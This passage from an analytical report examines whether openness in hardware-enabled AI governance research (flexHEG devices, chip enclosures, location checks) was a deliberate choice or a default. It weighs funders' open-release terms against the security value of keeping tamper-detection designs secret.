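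Ansari's survey also shows a risk of relying on the published record. He rated each of the 20 mechanisms by its most advanced publicly documented state, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He classed on-chip metering as plausible but lacking a working prototype. If a company had a working meter and kept it secret, his method would rate the technology too low.

The other risk is that people will rely on a published estimate more than the evidence for it justifies. Ansari takes two estimates by Aarne and his co-authors, CNAS's figure for development time and a further four years for widespread deployment, and adds them to get a total of between five and a half and eight years. He uses this total to warn that the mechanisms might not be ready while a few countries still dominate chip manufacturing and could require them. The warning may well be right, but it depends partly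 on an estimate that only the chip companies have the information to check.

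## Has the openness been a deliberate strategy or a default?

Ansari could rate only the mechanisms that someone had written about publicly, and most of that writing is free to read. Its availability doesn't show that anyone decided to be open, because a think tank that weighed the risks of publishing and went ahead would post the same PDF as one that never considered an alternative. An outsider would need some evidence of the decision to tell the two apart.

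### What would count as a decision

Five kinds of evidence would suggest a deliberate choice:

- a stated reason for releasing something or holding it back
- a written policy on what to publish, or a check for security risks before publication
- a funder's condition
- a licence that the team picked when it could have picked another
- a known case of a team keeping a finished result to itself

If a team is known to have withheld something, that is the strongest evidence that it published the rest deliberately, because it must have thought about what to release. A licence is weaker evidence, because although someone has to decide to put Apache 2.0 on a program, many people who post a preprint probably accept the usual licence without much thought.

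Other facts suggest the openness was a default. Think tanks exist partly to publish reports, and machine-learning researchers routinely post their papers on arXiv. Someone who follows these customs, has no access to secret material and has built nothing can publish everything they know without facing a hard choice about what to withhold.

| | CNAS and IAPS | RAND | FlexHEG researchers | Prototype builders | Nvidia |
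|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | CNAS: to prompt more research | None found | For the device, trust and outside audit; for the papers, none found | Mostly the funders' reasons | For the monitoring agent, auditability |
| Written policy or security review | None found | None found for this paper | None found | Lucid plans publication rules for its tests | None found for these tools |
| Funder's condition | None found | None found | Terms of the commission not known | One funder required open release by default, another preferred it | No outside funder |
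| Chosen open licence | Not known | Not known | Not known | Part of one funder's terms | Apache 2.0 for the agent and most of the attestation code |
| Known withholding | None | None | None | None confirmed | GPU firmware, chip designs, service code |
| Sensitive material to withhold | Probably little | Probably little in this paper | Perhaps details of one prototype | Probably some | A great deal |
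| Likely answer | Default | Default | Deliberate for the device, default for the papers | Deliberate in the grant terms, unclear in practice | Deliberate for the agent, industry default for the closed parts |

CNAS had no device to keep secret, and its examples came from products that anyone could buy. It saw a place for secrecy in other people's work, since it wanted intelligence agencies to help analyse possible attackers, but there is no sign that it applied the same thinking to its own report. The IAPS paper leaves out the locations of landmark servers. These would interest an attacker, but apparently nobody had chosen any sites.

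RAND is harder to judge because it also does classified research for the US government and presumably has people who review what it can release. These reviewers could have changed the working paper without readers knowing, though they would have found little to remove from a broad survey of mechanisms.

The flexHEG researchers explained why the device should be open but not why they published their papers. Petrie and colleagues thank 21 people for discussions and comments, including Kulp and Brass, who co-wrote the RAND and IAPS papers. This looks like ordinary informal peer review. Nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that anyone checked the text for information that could help an attacker.

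Petrie and Aarne outline one attack, which uses voltage glitching to get altered firmware past a signature check. They took it from published research, so repeating it gave attackers very little help. They don't appear to have discovered a new attack, so it is hard to know whether they would have published one.

Nvidia could have supplied its Fleet Intelligence agent only as a compiled program, as it does with its GPU firmware. Instead, it released the agent under an open licence and gave a reason, which is good evidence that the openness was deliberate. Keeping the firmware closed probably didn't require a decision about governance, because that is normal for chip companies.

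### What the funders asked for

The clearest written policy comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the prototypes. Its *Application Announcement* (2024) for the flexHEG grant round required grantees to release their work openly by default. They would publish written work under CC-BY, a licence that lets anyone reuse a text if they credit its author, and software under two open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0.

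The fund also gave examples of what a finished project might deliver. A team could build a prototype, release a video of it working, document how they built it and publish the software, firmware, circuit code and schematics. This would put the prototype at layer 5 of the six-layer scale. Another team might publish a report with a detailed design for one component.

The fund allowed "notable exceptions", and its example was the design of tamper-evidencing components, which might work less well if attackers could read about them. This seems to be the only written rule in the field that lets a team keep a governance design secret for security reasons. It seems to conflict with the rest of the call, where the fund says that flexHEG mechanisms would be fully open source so that outside auditors could check them. That would include the enclosure, one of flexHEG's two main parts. Perhaps the fund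 expected auditors to inspect the enclosure in private, but it didn't explain how the exception fits with the open-source requirement.

The fund's terms were probably connected to the researchers' aims. The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, invited funders to reuse its ideas and wording, and the call repeats some of its sentences almost exactly. The contact for applicants was Nora, presumably Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the interim report. That report had already required the device to be open, while the memo had not mentioned openness. The open-release condition therefore looks deliberate, but a single small group may have made that choice.

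It is hard to tell whether the condition worked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund confirms the $4.1 million figure, but only as the amount it expected to distribute. Of that, $2.7 million was to come from Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $400,000 from Borgeson. The fund hoped to award the grants by the end of 2024 and wanted prototypes within 12 months, so the first prototypes should have been ready around the end of 2025. Almost a year after that, searches had found no public code from Amodo or under the name flexHEG.

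The work may be late, or a team may have used the exception for tamper-evident parts. The final grant agreements may also have been less strict than the call for proposals.

Neither the MIT nor the Apache 2.0 licence requires a company to publish its changes to the code, so a chip manufacturer could take an open guarantee processor, modify it and sell it inside a closed product. These licences make it easier for companies to adopt the work, but they don't ensure that the final device would be as open as the flexHEG researchers wanted.

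The fund also had a legal reason for openness. It warned charities outside the US, UK, Canada and Australia that it might ask them for stricter open-source commitments, or impose other legal restrictions, to satisfy American charity law. For these grantees, open release would partly be a way to show that the money had served a charitable purpose.

In its 2025 call, which offered between $2 million and $10 million in total, Longview Philanthropy strongly preferred projects that would open source their results, but it did not require this. Applicants had to explain how they would share their findings, including any code and hardware designs. Longview would also fund companies with a good plan to sell the technology to chipmakers and AI developers. For location checks, it would accept either an open-source implementation or an organisation that could run the checks as a service.

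Longview's stated reason was to "maximize impact", which is different from wanting rivals to trust the device. A chip company is more likely to use a design it can read and copy for free. But it might prefer to buy a finished product from a supplier that maintains it, so the same aim can also justify a closed product.

Longview also wanted teams to attack existing security features on chips such as the H100, and was particularly interested in hardware flaws that the manufacturer can't patch once the chip is made. A method for exploiting such a flaw is probably the most dangerous thing a grantee could publish, because every chip already sold would stay vulnerable. Longview suggested dedicated teams, closed competitions for vetted experts and competitions open to anyone, but it set no rule for disclosing what they found. A team could reasonably tell Nvidia first, which would help Nvidia fix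 its next generation of chips, but the team would still have to decide whether to publish while the current chips were in use.

ARIA, which commissioned the three-part flexHEG report, uses several sets of terms. Under its *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), a template for research that it commissions, the contractor owns what it invents and should try to exploit it. The contractor must also notify ARIA before publishing any results, at least 30 days ahead where practicable and never less than 48 hours. None of these funders required anything closer to a pre-publication review, but the notice is meant to leave time to discuss a patent. It doesn't let ARIA block a paper because it might help an attacker. A separate clause directs contractors to consider risks to the public's physical safety and security, but doesn't mention publication.

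ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires grant recipients to publish or report publicly on their work within 18 months after the funding ends. They can delay this to protect confidential information or intellectual property, or for another substantial reason if ARIA agrees in writing. A security risk could presumably be such a reason.

ARIA seems to choose its openness terms for each programme. Its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025), a call for three-month projects costing up to £20,000 each, also required full openness. It used the same licences as the flexHEG round and added a promise not to use patents aggressively. ARIA described these terms as an exception to its usual approach, and the call excluded new hardware. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), which concerns AI agents, asks for open-source tools in one of its tracks.

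It is unclear which terms applied to the flexHEG report. The research contract seems the best fit, because ARIA commissioned the report and the basic-research letter is for work with no particular application in mind. The standard contract would have allowed but not required the researchers to publish. Two of the four people who wrote Part I also worked at ARIA, so ARIA had little need for a contract clause to learn what the report would contain.

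None of these funders forbade open release.

### Why a device for rivals would need an open design

Petrie and colleagues start from the premise that governments might accept limits on their AI development if each could check that the others were keeping to theirs. But thorough inspections could compromise a country's security, and might even speed up the AI race by passing its technology to competitors. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only whether the country had complied, but finding one that all the major powers trusted would be extremely hard.

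Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG device to replace this third party, inspecting a developer's work in detail while revealing very little of it. A government would have no reason to accept the device's findings about a rival, or to give the device access to its own secrets, unless the government's experts could find out exactly how the device worked. The design's openness would therefore allow AI developers to keep their work private.

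As with the off-switch, a published design doesn't seem to rule out a backdoor added in the factory. Longview Philanthropy thought hardware backdoors could be a significant barrier to trust, although it prioritised funding reviews of the problem, not direct work on detecting them. This limit doesn't favour secrecy, though, because without the design, inspectors who took a chip apart would have nothing to compare it with.

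The Survival and Flourishing Fund put more weight on outside audits, which could find accidental flaws as well as backdoors. But attackers can read the code too, and may have more time and money than the auditors.

In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Dalrymple (2025) argues that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, so that even the most capable attacker would lose to the most capable defender. He cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. It used formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. If he is right, an attacker would gain nothing from reading the source code of a fully verified guarantee processor.

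Getting there would take a lot of work. Dalrymple gives the example of adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers have formally verified, and proving the drivers correct too. He hopes AI can automate some of this. A proof also covers only what the specification requires. If the specification doesn't forbid secretly copying the customer's data, a program could do that and still pass, which is a good reason to let outsiders read the specification.

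### Would secrecy make the enclosure safer?

Dalrymple is less confident that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. There is no equivalent of a formal proof to show that a casing has no weak spot. The case for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's exception is strongest for these attacks, because a sensor may catch an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

Hidden sensors would work best against covert adversaries, who can't easily work out their chances of being caught tampering if they don't know what the casing can detect. Longview Philanthropy considers these adversaries the right target. It thinks governments can check the behaviour of ordinary companies without these mechanisms, and that nothing is likely to stop a hostile state from tampering openly.

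But this kind of secret is hard to keep once thousands of identical devices are in use. Suppose the Malaysian data centre has 10,000 accelerators in identical enclosures, and its owner ruins 20 of them to find out where the sensors are. The owner has lost 0.2% of the accelerators and can use what it learned on the other 9,980. Inspectors might ask about the 20 broken devices, but hardware fails so often in large data centres that some could pass for ordinary breakdowns.

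Dalrymple proposes secrets that differ from chip to chip. Tiny fuses would sit between layers of physically unclonable functions, which produce a key from small random manufacturing differences in each chip. The chip needs this key to decrypt its memory. An attacker who cut through the layers would disturb them and lose the key. The design could be public, and ruining 20 chips wouldn't reveal the key of the next one, though it might teach the attacker how to cut more carefully.

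Dalrymple also argues that designers should be able to list every way of getting information out of an enclosure, because anything that leaves has to cross its surface. They could then cover the surface with sensors and mask any leaks with ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise. This is a plausible argument from physics, but not a test result, and he says some parts of the problem remain unsolved.

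The value of secrecy therefore depends on who has to trust the device. For American export controls, the US government and the manufacturer could keep the sensors secret from smugglers, and the scheme could work without the owner's trust. But distrust would hurt sales, as the H20 dispute in China suggests. Under a treaty, the governments inspecting the enclosure would have to learn most of its secrets anyway. The fund's exception makes sense for a product used in export control, but it conflicts with the international purpose stated in the fund's call.

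### Trade secrets and shutdown features

Chip companies have their own reason for secrecy. They fear losing intellectual property, as O'Gara and colleagues described. The usual response is to put the governance mechanism in a separate block and publish only that block.

Petrie and Aarne note that flexHEG hardware spread deep through the accelerator might be harder for an attacker to disable, but it would also be harder for outsiders to audit. Putting it in a separate block protects the company's secrets and helps the auditors, but gives the attacker a clearer target. The company and the auditors would have to decide how much physical protection to give up.

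Another worry is that if a regulator can stop thousands of chips, a hacker or a hostile government might learn to do so too. David Reber of Nvidia argued that a built-in backdoor would create a weakness for attackers, which is a reason not to build one. Someone who wanted the control feature anyway might conclude that its details should stay secret, so that fewer people would know how to abuse it.

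Dalrymple draws the opposite conclusion because he worries about abuse by the authority itself. He wants owners to be able to trust that the hardware will block their work only under policies the authority has disclosed, with no "secret lever" for shutting down someone's system. He would still let the policies include some confidential data for evaluating models. This exception is sensible, since a developer who had seen the test could train a model to pass it.

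Disclosure would expose an abusive rule but might not stop it in time. Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to update the policies as often as every ten minutes so that they can respond to an AI emergency. Someone who stole enough of the signing keys could use equally fast updates to stop a large number of chips before anyone had read the new rule. His design could partly guard against this by requiring several parties to approve an update and by letting an update permanently rule out certain future policies. These safeguards rely on secret keys and on limits built into the device, so they would work just as well if the design were public.

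### The work that nobody can count

A survey of publications will make a field look open however much of its work is secret, because unpublished projects don't appear in it. Suppose ten teams have designed enclosures for AI chips and six have kept their designs secret. An outsider would find four designs, all of them public, just as if only four teams existed and all of them had published.

The rumoured US government work on tamper defences and Nvidia's private demonstrations of its location software suggest that some closed work exists, but they don't show how much.

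A team that keeps a design secret may also keep its reasons secret, and an organisation's rules for reviewing sensitive papers may be internal. The lack of a known disclosure policy is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has one. This evidence is strongest for small groups such as IAPS, which probably had little secret material to protect, and weakest for RAND, Nvidia and governments.

Grant lists are a fairer sample than published papers, because a funder names the projects before anyone knows what they will produce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed nine grants whose amounts add up to its total of $4.1 million, so it doesn't seem to have left out any large ones. Someone could ask each grantee what it built, what it released and whether it used the exception for tamper-evident parts. If most of them had finished their prototypes and released nothing, the field would be much less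 open than its papers suggest.

Even that sample would have gaps. The fund keeps unsuccessful applications private, so a team it turned down could have continued with other money and published nothing. Classified projects would also be missing, since governments have no reason to list them publicly.
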